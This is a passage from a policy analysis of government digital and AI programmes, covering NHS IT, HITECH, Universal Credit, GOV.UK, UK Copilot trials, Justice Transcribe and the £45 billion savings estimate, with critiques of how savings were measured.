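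The NHS IT programme seems to have cost less than originally forecast, because the NHS got far fewer systems than planned. The final cost was £9.8 billion, about 0.8 times the 2006 forecast of £12.4 billion, although the two totals may not use the same prices. A study of cost overruns would therefore count the programme as a success, even though it is one of the best-known failures in British government IT.

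### Paying American hospitals to buy their own

Under the HITECH Act of 2009, the United States instead let hospitals and doctors choose their own electronic records systems from a list of certified products. The federal government paid those that could show "meaningful use", such as entering prescriptions electronically and recording particular facts about each patient. The subsidies came to about $30 billion.

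Hospitals adopted electronic records very rapidly after the Act's subsidies began. Fewer than 10% used them before the Act, and by 2014, 97% of those that reported had a certified system, according to Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen (2021), in *The Impact of Healthcare IT on Clinical Quality, Productivity and Workers*. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* reports a rise from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015. The 83.8% figure is probably lower because owning a certified system is easier than using one. The Act applied to the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group, and some hospitals would have bought systems anyway. Still, few had done so in the decades when the technology was available without a subsidy, so money looks very much like the binding constraint on the adoption of records.

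The comparison with England also suggests that a shortage of central funding was not why 122 English hospital trusts had only 19 systems between them. HITECH's subsidies were worth roughly $100 per American, while the National Programme cost about £185 per person in England. The two sums aren't equivalent, because American hospitals added their own money and the English total covers networks and much else as well as records. The difference in adoption more likely arose because American hospitals picked systems they thought they could use.

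The records' effect on productivity was less impressive. In 2005, researchers at RAND estimated that healthcare IT could save the United States between $142 billion and $371 billion over 15 years. A second RAND study found in 2013 that the savings had not appeared. Bronsoler and colleagues, who describe both studies, report that providers did not share information with each other, many staff did not accept the systems, and the way hospitals were paid gave them little reason to cut costs. They conclude from their own survey of the research that healthcare IT improves care and lowers costs, but that the effects so far are modest, slow to arrive and very uneven.

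The delay fits the productivity J-curve described earlier, so a judgement in 2013 may have been premature. Later evidence is only a little more encouraging. Murphy, Wang and Boland (2020), in *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds*, cite studies in which meeting the government's standard made no difference to spending per patient or to hospitals' operating margins. The evidence that electronic records make care safer is stronger. Murphy and colleagues also examined whether hospitals that went well beyond the standard did better than others, using a sample of 2,362 hospitals in 2016, and found no consistent pattern. In hospitals with middling scores for patient satisfaction, more electronic ordering of laboratory tests was associated with slightly lower satisfaction. Their data cover a single year, so they can't show whether the ordering system caused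 this.

Digital spending can be worthwhile even when its total benefit is modest. *The Impact of Health Information Technology on Hospital Productivity* estimates that each additional unit of IT brought hospitals a high return, but that the total benefit was modest even after their use of IT had more than tripled. Both can be true because computers are a small part of what a hospital spends. A good investment in IT can therefore do little for a budget made up mostly of salaries, which is a problem for a finance ministry that expects digital projects to close a large budget gap.

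The terms of the subsidy may also have limited the results. The government had products tested before hospitals installed them, but the planned checks after installation were never effective, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*. Hospitals therefore had much more reason to buy a system and meet the standard for using it than to reorganise their work around it.

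Bronsoler and colleagues describe research by Miller and Tucker, which found that law mattered too. Hospitals in American states that tightened their medical privacy laws reduced their adoption of electronic records by about 24%, apparently because a system is worth less to a hospital that can't exchange records with its neighbours. A subsidy could offset that loss, but it would pay hospitals to put up with a rule that the state could have written differently.

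### Online forms in Germany, old systems in Britain

Germany's Online Access Act of 2017 required federal, state and local governments to offer their services online by the end of 2022. Officials drew up a list of 575 services, and in 2020 the federal government added about €3 billion from its pandemic stimulus. When the deadline passed, most of the 575 services were still not available online throughout the country.

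The stimulus money came three years into a five-year task, so late funding may be part of the reason. But Germany has 16 states and around 11,000 municipalities, which run most of the services people use and have their own computer systems. If one state builds an online form for a building permit, a town in another state still has to agree to use it and connect it to its own software. The federal government could pay for the form but could not make the town use it or connect it. The Act also carried no penalty for missing the deadline.

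The law also dealt mainly with how people apply. An authority could put a form online and have a clerk print the completed form and type it into an old system. That saves the applicant a trip to the office but leaves the authority's costs roughly unchanged.

Britain has had the same difficulty for longer. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) counts 11 government digital strategies in 25 years, all meant to deal with ease of use, efficiency and legacy systems. They tended to improve the pages the public sees and leave the older systems underneath in place. The auditors judged that attempts at digital transformation in the previous decade had "little lasting success".

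The Treasury then provided more money, committing £8 billion in 2021 to digital change over the three years to 2024-25, including £2.7 billion for cyber security and legacy systems. Yet DSIT's estimate of the share of central government systems that are legacy rose slightly between 2023 and 2024.

This is weak evidence against the case for investment, because replacing a large system takes more than two years. Departments were also still finding out which old systems they had, so part of the rise may come from better counting. The £8 billion included nothing extra for inflation, and the work had to compete with departments' other priorities. DSIT found that money meant for legacy systems frequently goes elsewhere, so technical teams may not get to spend everything a spending review commits.

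### Programmes that delivered

GOV.UK opened in 2012 as a single website for the British government, and within three years it had replaced 1,882 separate sites. The task was large, but its builders could move one organisation's pages at a time and correct mistakes the same day. They also didn't have to change the computers that calculate taxes or pay pensions, so GOV.UK succeeded in the part of digital government that the auditors think previous strategies had favoured.

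After Britain voted to leave the European Union, citizens of other EU countries who lived there had to prove their residence in order to stay. For the EU Settlement Scheme, the Home Office built an online service that took most of this proof from existing tax and benefit records. DSIT reports that the scheme automated residency checks for over 6 million people "at record pace", and credits digital and policy teams from three departments for working together.

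Conditions were unusually good. The scheme was new, so the Home Office could design the rules and software together and had no existing cases to transfer. It also had a political deadline that nobody in government could ignore. The scheme depended on tax and benefits systems that are among the oldest in government, but the team found a way to read data from them without replacing them. This suggests that a legacy system is less of an obstacle when a new service needs only a few facts from it.

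DSIT's accounts of both programmes are short and favourable, and they come from the government that ran the programmes. They don't include budgets or final costs, so readers can reasonably conclude that the programmes worked, but not that they were cheap.

GOV.UK One Login, which is unfinished, is meant to replace 44 ways of signing in to central government services with one. DSIT puts the investment at about £305 million and the benefits at around £1.75 billion over five years, or £5.70 for every pound invested. The benefits figure is a forecast, like the £10.7 billion that the health department expected from the National Programme.

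If its cost stays at £305 million, One Login needs only about 17% of its forecast benefits to break even. By October 2024, people had created more than 3 million accounts, which gave access to an initial 50 services. One Login's predecessor, GOV.UK Verify, had run into trouble mainly because it did not work for everyone who needed it.

The National Audit Office worries that departments may not prioritise connecting their services to One Login. The savings come when a department switches off its own sign-in system, and until then the government pays for both. The central team can build a good product with its £305 million, but it needs other departments to give up sign-in systems that already work for them.

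### Universal Credit

Universal Credit merges six British benefits into one monthly payment, and whether it counts as a failure or a success depends on the year in which it is judged. The government planned to finish introducing it by October 2017 at an expected cost of £2.4 billion. By early 2013 the government's own reviewers were so worried that it stopped and reset the programme. The Department for Work and Pensions had spent £425 million by April 2013, and it wrote off £34 million of software it could not use.

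The department had enough money and attention from ministers, but it had tried to specify and build a very complicated system quickly, before settling in detail how the new benefit would work. After the reset, it kept the first system running for simple claims while a smaller team with more in-house specialists built a second one. The team tried the new system on a few claimants and changed it before extending it to more places.

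Only the second system lasted. DSIT now lists Universal Credit among Britain's standout digital services, and NISTA records that the last phase of moving people onto it met its objectives and left the major projects portfolio in the year to March 2026. That is more than eight years after the original date.

The Universal Credit reset is some of the better evidence for the view that organisation matters most. The way of working changed and the result improved, while the department, the policy and the political support stayed much the same. But the recovery also needed a funder willing to pay for a second attempt. The department got many more years and more money than it had planned for, and if the Treasury had held it to the original budget and date, Universal Credit would have been remembered as a failure, like the National Programme.

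It also shows how hard it would have been to apply the J-curve at the time. Patience in 2013 was justified for the programme as a whole but not for the £34 million of software, where waiting would only have increased the loss.

### Do American states save by spending on IT?

Each of these programmes is a single case. Pang, Tafti and Krishnan (2014) instead compared American state governments and found that those with higher IT spending had lower total spending. This is the most direct statistical support for the idea that digital investment pays for itself.

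Comparing states is sensible because they provide broadly similar services under the same federal system, and there are enough of them to allow for differences in population, income and so on. Looking at the whole budget also avoids relying on a department's own account of what a project has saved.

It may not show cause and effect, though. A state with a competent budget office might both control its payroll and invest sensibly in computers. Its total spending would then be low and its IT spending high even if the computers saved nothing. Garicano and Heaton's police study, described earlier, is a reason to take this possibility seriously, since computers had no detectable effect in departments that had not also changed how they worked.

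Recessions could produce the same pattern. Suppose a state has to pay out $200 million more in unemployment and health benefits, and postpones $20 million of IT work to help cover it. Its IT spending falls by $20 million and its total spending rises by $180 million. From those two figures alone, each dollar cut from IT seems to have added nine dollars to total spending, but the recession caused both changes. Researchers can adjust for the state of the economy, but only as far as their data capture it.

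A better test would require some states to receive extra IT money for reasons unrelated to how well they were run, just as a lottery assigned smartcards to subdistricts in Andhra Pradesh. Without such a test, the finding is consistent with the case for investment but doesn't establish it.

### Money as a necessary or a sufficient condition

| Programme | Funding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NHS National Programme for IT | £9.8 billion in the final forecast | National networks worked; most hospitals did not get the planned records system |
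| HITECH Act | About $30 billion in subsidies | Nearly all hospitals adopted electronic records; gains in productivity were modest |
| Online Access Act | About €3 billion added in 2020 | Most services missed the 2022 deadline |
| Universal Credit | £2.4 billion planned | Reset in 2013, completed more than eight years late |
| GOV.UK | Not given by DSIT | Replaced 1,882 websites in three years |
| EU Settlement Scheme | Not given by DSIT | Automated residency checks for over 6 million people |
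| GOV.UK One Login | About £305 million | In use and growing; £1.75 billion of benefits is a forecast |

The table can't show how often well-funded programmes succeed, because its cases weren't chosen at random. Auditors investigate programmes that have gone wrong, and governments publicise those that have gone right. An ordinary project that finishes on budget attracts attention from neither, although it is the typical project on Flyvbjerg and colleagues' figures.

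One clear exception is enough to show that money is not sufficient. The National Programme had more money per person than HITECH's subsidies provided and delivered far fewer hospital systems. HITECH is a more interesting exception because the money did what it was meant to do, and then the next constraint appeared. Hospitals had the records but shared them poorly and had little reason to use them to save money. In the first section's terms, F had risen and O was now the limit.

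It is harder to tell from these programmes whether money is necessary, because all of them were funded. The successes suggest that the amount needed depends heavily on the task. One Login's £305 million is about 3% of what the National Programme cost, but One Login is a much narrower job, and nobody could have digitised the records of every English hospital for that sum.

The strongest evidence that money is necessary would come from projects that were never funded, such as a sound proposal that a treasury turned down or a repair that a department kept postponing. Studies of overruns leave these out because they include only projects with a final cost, and ratings of major projects cover only those that exist. The DVLA's delayed repair is known only because somebody mentioned it to a reviewer. An official who relies on the published record will therefore see a lot of wasted spending on digital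 programmes but very little of the consequences of not funding them.

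## What trials of AI in public services have found

A large digital programme changes a service's funding, software and management all at once, so it's hard to tell which of them mattered. Trials of AI tools are smaller and simpler, because a department usually keeps its budget and procedures and gives some of its staff a new tool. This comes close to the test of movement from the first section. If the service improves, a shortage of technology was at least part of what held it back.

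Most government trials of AI ask staff how much time they think the tool saves. Few also check whether claimants get decisions sooner or whether the department spends less.

### Three evaluations of one office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It drafts emails, summarises meetings and searches an organisation's files. In autumn 2024, twelve British government organisations gave it to 20,000 staff, and the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports the combined results. Two of the twelve also published their own evaluations, the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). Because the trials overlap, the three reports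 are not independent pieces of evidence.

| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | Department for Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Length | Three months | Three months | Six months |
| Participants | Staff of 12 organisations | About 70% volunteers, 30% a random sample | Volunteers and colleagues' nominees, all in central offices |
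| Comparison group | None | None for the diaries, five people for the timed tasks | 2,535 staff without Copilot |
| Self-reported evidence | 7,115 survey replies | 300 diaries covering one week | 1,716 survey replies from users |
| Observed evidence | Usage logs | Usage logs and timed tasks | None |
| Main result | 26 minutes saved a day | Small time savings, no evidence of higher productivity | 19 minutes saved a day |

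To calculate the figure of 26 minutes saved a day, the Government Digital Service asked people to choose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour. It then used the midpoint of each range, counting the top one as 60 minutes. About 17% noticed no clear saving, while more than a third said they saved over half an hour a day.

Only 36% of licence holders replied to the survey, and they were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, whereas about 20% of all licence holders did nothing with it in a typical month, according to the logs. The average saving across all 20,000 licence holders would be about 9 minutes if non-respondents saved no time, and about 18 minutes if they saved half as much as respondents.

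The Department for Business and Trade collected more detail by asking participants to record, for one week, each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken otherwise. The analysts then counted the time spent on a task as a loss if nobody used what Copilot produced, or if the person did the task only because they had Copilot. For example, if an official spent half an hour making a picture for a briefing that didn't need one, that would count as half an hour lost, however long a designer would have taken.

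After these corrections, the average saving of 1.5 hours on generating an image became a loss of half an hour, and the saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

The department didn't publish a daily total. Multiplying its average saving for each type of task by the number of times that task appears gives a rough estimate of about 600 hours in the week, or 24 minutes a working day for each of the 300 people. Without the corrections, the estimate would be nearly an hour a day. So the evaluation that found no evidence of higher productivity recorded about the same time saving as the one that reported 26 minutes.

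The two evaluations reached different conclusions because the Department for Business and Trade also asked whether the saved time had raised productivity. It found no robust evidence that it had, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. But productivity wasn't a main aim of the evaluation, and the analysts collected little data on it and interviewed only six of those colleagues, so the findings fall far short of showing that Copilot has no effect on productivity.

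The department's usage logs provide a check that doesn't depend on memory. On an average working day, only about 30% of licence holders used Copilot. Licence holders averaged 72 actions each over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. To save 26 minutes a day at that rate, each action would have to save 23 minutes. Summarising a long meeting might save that much, but people recorded a saving of about 12 minutes per email in their diaries. Those who kept diaries probably used Copilot more than their colleagues, so the average saving across all 1,000 licences is likely to be well below 24 minutes.

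### Timing people at work

The Department for Business and Trade also watched six people do four short tasks with Copilot and five people do them without it. A second analyst scored the results out of five without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
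| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Only eleven people took part, so one unusually quick or careless participant could change any of these results, and the department treats them as supplementary. Still, they conflict with the reports of people who kept diaries, who believed that Copilot saved them over half an hour on each piece of data analysis. In the timed data analysis task, Copilot users were slower and less accurate. On slides, they were nearly eight minutes faster but made far more mistakes. An official who leaves those mistakes for a manager to find has passed the work on, but would still record a saving in a diary.

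Summarising went much better. Copilot users took less than a third of the time and produced more accurate summaries. This is the task that matters most in the benefits office described earlier, where an AI tool summarises the evidence for assessors.

### What the 19 minutes measure

The Department for Work and Pensions improved on the other two evaluations by including a large comparison group of staff without Copilot, in similar grades and business areas. It asked both Copilot users and the comparison group how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, then used statistical regression to adjust for differences between the groups such as age, grade and type of job.

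The figure of 19 minutes a day is the average saving per task across eight tasks, not the total saving for the day. The savings range from 9 minutes on summarising meetings to 26 on searching for information, and add up to 155 minutes a day, which is hardly believable. The department also asked users directly how much time they saved. Of those users, 30% said over an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes and 27% said less than 30. Applying to these answers the method that the Government Digital Service used on its own gives about 37 minutes a day.

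The adjustment for enthusiasm about AI is another problem. It raised the estimated time saving from 10–12 minutes to 19. The department suggests that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, so a simple comparison hides part of what Copilot saves them. That is possible, but the survey asked users how interested they had been in Copilot after they had used it for months, and a good experience may have led them to remember more interest than they had. In that case the adjustment could distort the estimate. Nobody had measured either group before the trial, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

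All three evaluations covered scheduling meetings, and their results differ so much that the figures for single tasks are weak evidence. The Government Digital Service found that AI saved 9 minutes and the Department for Work and Pensions found that it saved 19, while the Department for Business and Trade found that it added about 36 minutes each time, based on only 14 diary entries.

Staff liked the tool. In the cross-government trial, 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it. In the Department for Business and Trade, neurodiverse staff were significantly more likely than others to recommend it, and one user with ADHD said it had "levelled the playing field". These benefits matter even if the tool saves no time. But since April 2025 everyone in the Department for Work and Pensions has had a free version of Copilot with fewer features, so its budget decision now depends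 on how much more the paid version offers, and the trial didn't compare the two.

### From minutes to money

A finance ministry can use staff costs to value these minutes. Suppose an employee costs £45,000 a year, like the assessors in the benefits office, and works 225 days of 7.4 hours (444 minutes). Saving one minute every day is then worth £45,000 / 444, or about £101 a year, and saving 26 minutes is worth about £2,635. At an assumed licence price of £250 a year, the return is more than ten to one.

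Each row of the table below adds an assumption to the ones above it.

| Step | Added assumption | Minutes a day | Value per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey result | People estimate their own savings correctly | 26 | £2,635 |
| All licence holders | Those who didn't reply save half as much | 18 | £1,824 |
| Useful time | Half goes on unused outputs and extra tasks | 9 | £912 |
| Cashable saving | Managers turn a quarter of what remains into unfilled posts | 2.25 | £228 |

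After licence costs, the first row gives a benefit of almost £2.4 million a year for 1,000 staff, while the last row gives a loss of £22,000.

The second and fourth assumptions are guesses. The third is based on the corrections at the Department for Business and Trade, which removed more than half of the reported saving. That assumption may be too harsh, since some people probably allowed for wasted effort when they answered the survey.

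The last step, turning saved time into fewer posts, is the most likely to fail. Nine minutes is 2% of a working day. Across an office of 20 assessors, that adds up to 180 minutes, or two-fifths of one post, but no manager can cut two-fifths of a post when the saved time is scattered across 20 people's days. A department of 1,000 could in principle do without 20 posts, but only if it moved work between teams to combine the saved time. None of the three evaluations reports an attempt to do this. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of the users who saved time used it for other work.

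That work may well be valuable, and if it is worth what the staff are paid, even nine minutes of it a day is worth several times the price of the licence. But it helps the public only if it is done at the stage where cases are waiting. Writing head office emails faster, for example, does not raise the number of claims the assessors decide above 60 a day.

However, a cheap tool doesn't need to save much cash. A £250 licence pays for itself if managers can turn 27% of the nine minutes into lower spending, or less than 10% of the full 26. That is much easier to achieve than the Tony Blair Institute's estimate described earlier, which relies on AI eventually saving about a fifth of working time, compared with 6% for 26 minutes.

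### Notes from probation meetings

Tools built for one job are more likely to address a bottleneck. Probation officers in England and Wales supervise people serving sentences in the community and must write up every meeting. The Ministry of Justice and the prison and probation service developed Justice Transcribe, which records these meetings and drafts the notes.

Early pilots in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales cut the time spent on notes by 75%, according to the Ministry of Justice, and staff rated the tools 4.5 out of 5. The probation service gave Justice Transcribe to all probation officers in February and March 2026. The February edition of the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) counted just over 150,000 meetings in the first four months, and the August edition counted more than 1.2 million by 29 July.

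The software recorded the number of meetings, but officials estimated the time saved. They assumed that the software saves about ten minutes per meeting and multiplied by 1.2 million meetings to get 200,000 hours. The ministry calls the result illustrative and notes that it ignores differences in meeting length and summary quality. If the true saving were five minutes per meeting, the total would be 100,000 hours.

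The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, published in October 2026, uses the tool as a case study for other public bodies. It puts the possible saving at 450,000 staff hours a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. At ten minutes saved per meeting, reaching that total would require 2.7 million meetings a year. Between February and July the service recorded meetings at a rate of about 2.3 million a year, so the estimate is plausible if the ten-minute figure is right and use keeps growing.

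On the working year assumed above, 450,000 hours is the time of about 270 full-time staff. The National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025) found 5,636 probation officers in post in March 2025, 79% of the target, which left the service about 1,500 short. The tool might fill a little under a fifth of that gap. That is a real gain for a service that can't recruit enough people, and hiring staff to work the same hours would cost about £12 million a year at £45,000 a post. The £12 million is not a cashable saving, though, because the service is already short of officers and has no posts to cut.

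Staff also reported better records and better conversations with the people they supervise. The ministry could test whether this leads to fewer missed appointments or less reoffending. The easiest way would have been to introduce the tool to probation regions in a random order, as Andhra Pradesh did with smartcards in its subdistricts. This would have added little cost, but the ministry introduced the tool everywhere within two months. It is now considering the tool for prisons, courts and policing, where it could still randomise the order.

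### Six cases at the Department for Work and Pensions

A week after the probation case study, the National Audit Office published *DWP's approach to innovation*, a broader review of the Department for Work and Pensions. It covers six examples, including trials of new ways to support jobseekers and AI tools that help keep child maintenance payments flowing and produce staff training materials. The auditors concluded that the department was experimenting in valuable ways, with "indications of positive impact" on customer service and productivity.

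The auditors chose the six cases to show what helps and hinders innovation, not to measure its effects, so the cases are better evidence about how the department manages trials than about AI. They thought the department had many of the right foundations, including small tests before wider use, but found that it needed to share lessons better and make staff more confident about trying new things.

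The department can't yet measure the effect of AI on child maintenance cases. In August 2026 an MP asked what percentage of these cases caseworkers handled with help from AI, and the department replied that it doesn't hold the figure (UK Parliament, *Children*, 2026). Without knowing which cases involved AI, nobody can compare them with the rest to see whether parents received their money sooner. Recording AI use would probably cost very little, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the missing data.

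### A council's phone calls

Hillingdon Council in west London reportedly saves £5 for every £1 it spends on an AI voice system for phone calls. This is far higher than the returns promised for most of the programmes in the previous section. Phone calls are a sensible place to look for high returns because councils get many simple, repetitive enquiries.

A ratio like this can mean two different things. In an invented example, a council pays £100,000 a year for a system that handles 100,000 calls, each of which would have taken £5 of staff time. The staff time saved is worth £500,000, or £5 for every £1 spent. If the council then employs fewer call-centre staff and its pay bill falls by £500,000, the saving is cashable. If it keeps the same staff and they answer the remaining calls more quickly, residents get a better service but the council is £100,000 worse off. Some callers will also ring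 back because the system misunderstood them, and a count of completed calls would include their first calls as successes.

### Chest scans in English hospitals

University College London researchers studied AI tools that were much harder to introduce. In 2023 NHS England set aside £21 million for 66 hospital trusts to use AI that helps staff read chest X-rays and scans. The researchers followed how the hospitals bought and installed the tools. They had no comparison group and did not test whether patients did better.

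Signing the contracts took between four and ten months longer than planned. By June 2025, a year and a half after the contracts should have been in place, 23 of the 66 trusts still weren't using the tools with patients. The researchers blamed the slow contracting, old and varied hospital IT systems, and the difficulty of getting time from overworked clinical staff.

The hospitals had money to buy the software that was available, so neither the technology nor the price of the tool explains the delay. People who see investment as the main constraint would expect old IT systems and overworked staff, and £21 million spread over 66 trusts is only about £320,000 each. The slow contracting fits better with the view that organisation is the main constraint.

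Comparing the rollout with Justice Transcribe also gives a result for the camels and hippos test from the first section. Probation officers needed little more than a recording and a draft, and within six months of the national launch they had used the tool in over a million meetings. The chest tools had to exchange images with each hospital's systems, and a third of the trusts got stuck. We would expect this pattern if upfront investment is scarce. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a misread scan can kill someone and hospitals are right to be slower with a medical tool than with a note-taker.

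### AI tutors with and without a teacher

Schools have produced some of the best-designed trials, because researchers can assign pupils or classes at random and set everyone the same test. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), Google DeepMind reports a trial in which teachers guided pupils' use of its Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. That gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The strongest pupils gained most.

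Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khan Academy, an online learning service, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils seldom used its AI tutor, and their small gains with it were similar to those from Khan Academy alone.

Sierra Leone is far poorer than Tennessee, so money can't explain why the tutor did better there. Teachers in Sierra Leone built the tutor into their lessons, while pupils in Tennessee could easily ignore it, and this may explain the difference. But the two trials used different products, and pupils who are further behind may gain more from any extra teaching. Google also has an interest in its product doing well. A better test of teacher support would give the same tutor to two groups of schools and support the teachers in only one.

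If it did, the support is a complementary investment that the software's price doesn't include. Teachers' time is a cost even when it isn't billed separately, and a ministry that budgets only for licences may get results like those in Tennessee.

### Why so few projects can show a benefit

These trials are unusual in having published results. DSIT found that only 8% of the British government's AI projects showed measurable benefits and only 16% had forecast their costs. The 8% figure doesn't show that AI failed in the other 92% of projects.

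A project that doesn't collect data on its results can't show a measurable benefit, even if it works. If a fifth of projects collect proper data and 40% of those find a benefit, only 8% of all projects will show one. The success rate among the unmeasured projects could be higher or lower than 40%. Garicano and Heaton's police study found no effect of computers alone in years of data, which is evidence that the effect was small. By contrast, an AI project with no data from before it began provides hardly any evidence of whether the tool worked.

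If an AI tool had halved a department's waiting list, the department would probably have noticed, and ministers would have announced it. So the lack of evidence counts slightly against very large and widespread benefits, but not against modest ones of the kind staff describe.

The lack of cost forecasts is perhaps more worrying. Benefits are often hard to measure and may take years to arrive, but a team about to buy a tool can at least estimate what the licences, training and connections to other systems will cost.

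American agencies publish more about their projects but not much more about the results. Their 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI across 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier (Ramos, 2026, *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*). Ramos argues that governments should instead count faster approvals, shorter waits and fewer wrongful refusals, and gives the example of Wisconsin's licensing department, which used AI to speed up licences for nurses, builders and other workers. The department issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period. Because people started work sooner, they earned an estimated $54 million in extra wages. This is the right sort of measure, but a comparison with earlier years can't separate the effect of AI from that of a rise in applications or other changes at the time.

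The evidence is also dated. The Copilot trials began in autumn 2024, and the evaluations came out five to ten months after the trials ended. The Department for Work and Pensions warns that its findings may not apply to later versions. AI has since improved a great deal, and better models can largely remove some of the weaknesses in these trials, such as poor slides and spreadsheet mistakes. The Excel result is therefore not good evidence of what AI can't do in late 2026.

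Other findings will probably last longer. A better model won't make managers combine small time savings into usable staff time, give a probation service the 1,500 officers it lacks, or replace a hospital's imaging system. It could widen the gap between what staff can do with AI and what the service gets from it. Departments could keep up with the technology more easily if they measured the service's performance rather than the tool's. An office that routinely tracks how many claims it decides, how long people wait and what each decision costs can start to see the difference within weeks of switching models, without commissioning an evaluation that comes out after the new model has itself been replaced.

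## What happened when savings were taken before AI delivered them

A finance ministry sets budgets years ahead, so it often has to decide a department's funding before it knows how much an AI tool will save. It can provide money upfront and cut the budget once the savings appear, or it can cut the budget immediately and leave the department to find the savings. The second approach treats AI as a substitute for funding. It is risky because the department has to manage on the smaller budget even if the technology doesn't work.

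Britain has mostly scheduled its cuts for the end of the decade and provided some money first. The United States cut the staff of two large agencies within months in 2025.

### The £45 billion estimate

In January 2025 DSIT claimed that fully digitising British public services could bring over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called this "a £45bn jackpot", according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*. The details came out over the following months, largely because members of both Houses of Parliament kept asking for them.

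A minister's answer from April, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), divides the total into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud. These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding. Nearly four-fifths of the benefit therefore depends on saving staff time, and the trials of office assistants suggest that saved time is hard to turn into cash.

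The government scaled up an internal analysis of central government, the NHS and the police to the whole public sector. The £36 billion from automation was the cautious end of a range that went up to £72 billion, which is probably why DSIT gave the benefit as a range, "4-7% of public sector spend". Public spending is about £1.2 trillion a year, so the £45 billion total is just under 4%. With £72 billion from automation, the total would be £82 billion, or just under 7%.

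The civil service accounts for only a small part of the benefit. *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector*, an article by the British campaign group Connected by Data, cites a parliamentary answer that put the possible gains from AI in the civil service at £4.8 billion a year. Most of the £45 billion would have to come from hospitals, councils, schools and police forces, which make many of their own decisions about staff and technology.

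Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told MPs that the method behind the £45 billion figure was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess". She expected some large, easy gains that don't depend on legacy systems, followed by many small ones. A team might spend a year and a half saving 1% when it could have done something more useful. If she is right, saving the full £45 billion could be technically possible but not worth pursuing.

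Ministers said that a "sizable proportion" of the benefits would be cashable and that achieving them would take substantial investment, but they gave no figure for either. A peer asked for both figures in late April. The answer in May, also on Parallel Parliament, was that the estimate was meant to "highlight the value at stake". It gave no timetable either. By June, a minister was describing the benefits as "up to £45 billion", according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2025), although in January that figure had been the minimum.

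### Why the Treasury left it out of the budget

Nobody took £45 billion out of departments' budgets. In April 2025 a peer asked whether the official fiscal forecasts included the figure. In an answer published on Parallel Parliament, the Treasury called it a long-term potential benefit and left any judgement to the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent forecaster. An MP later asked why the figure was missing from the June Spending Review. In Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), Darren Jones, the minister in charge of public spending, called it a long-term estimate and pointed to the savings targets that departments had agreed.

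This was a reasonable answer, because the Treasury can't subtract savings from a budget that covers a few years if they have no date and no known cost. It planned for almost £14 billion a year of efficiencies by 2028-29, less than a third of the £45 billion headline figure. That target covers efficiencies of every kind, and the IFS notes that £9 billion of it is supposed to come from the NHS. But other ministers kept using the larger figure. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that the AI minister cited it again in September, when an MP asked how AI might affect public spending.

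The Treasury was also stricter about individual projects. According to Connected by Data, it wanted investment proposals to show a cashable return within three years. The benefits office's AI tool, which pays for itself in two years, would pass if the office cut its spending to match, but replacing a large legacy system usually wouldn't. The Treasury evidently made exceptions, because the Spending Review provides more than £800 million for shared personnel and finance systems, with expected benefits of over £115 million a year by 2028-29. At that rate, recovering the money would take about seven years.

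A three-year limit leaves few areas where AI could produce savings. Connected by Data argues that a service with a backlog will spend any time it saves on clearing the backlog, so it won't cut posts. The best candidates for savings are clerical jobs where demand is steady, but departments have already removed many of those. Between 2010 and 2024, the Department for Work and Pensions cut its most junior administrative grades by 63%, and HMRC cut them by 59%.

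Clearing a backlog in one public body can still save money in another. If a council uses AI to assess elderly patients' care needs sooner, the patients can leave hospital sooner, and the hospital saves money on beds. But the council pays for the tool and gets none of the saving. A finance ministry could fix this by splitting the saving between them, which would cost little but would require it to consider the two budgets together.

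### Cuts and upfront money side by side

The Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* requires departments to cut their administration budgets by 16% in real terms by 2029-30, saving £2.2 billion a year. These budgets pay for running the departments themselves rather than for frontline services. The government had announced a 15% cut that spring, and around 10,000 civil servants could lose their jobs as a result, according to Big Issue's *Don't justify spending cuts with 'overinflated' promises on AI, Labour told*. Experts in the article warned ministers not to justify the cuts with exaggerated claims about AI.

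But the review also set up a £3.25 billion Transformation Fund to pay for reform over three years. The table compares administration budgets, in cash terms, with the parts of the fund clearly meant for digital technology and AI.

| | 2025-26 | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
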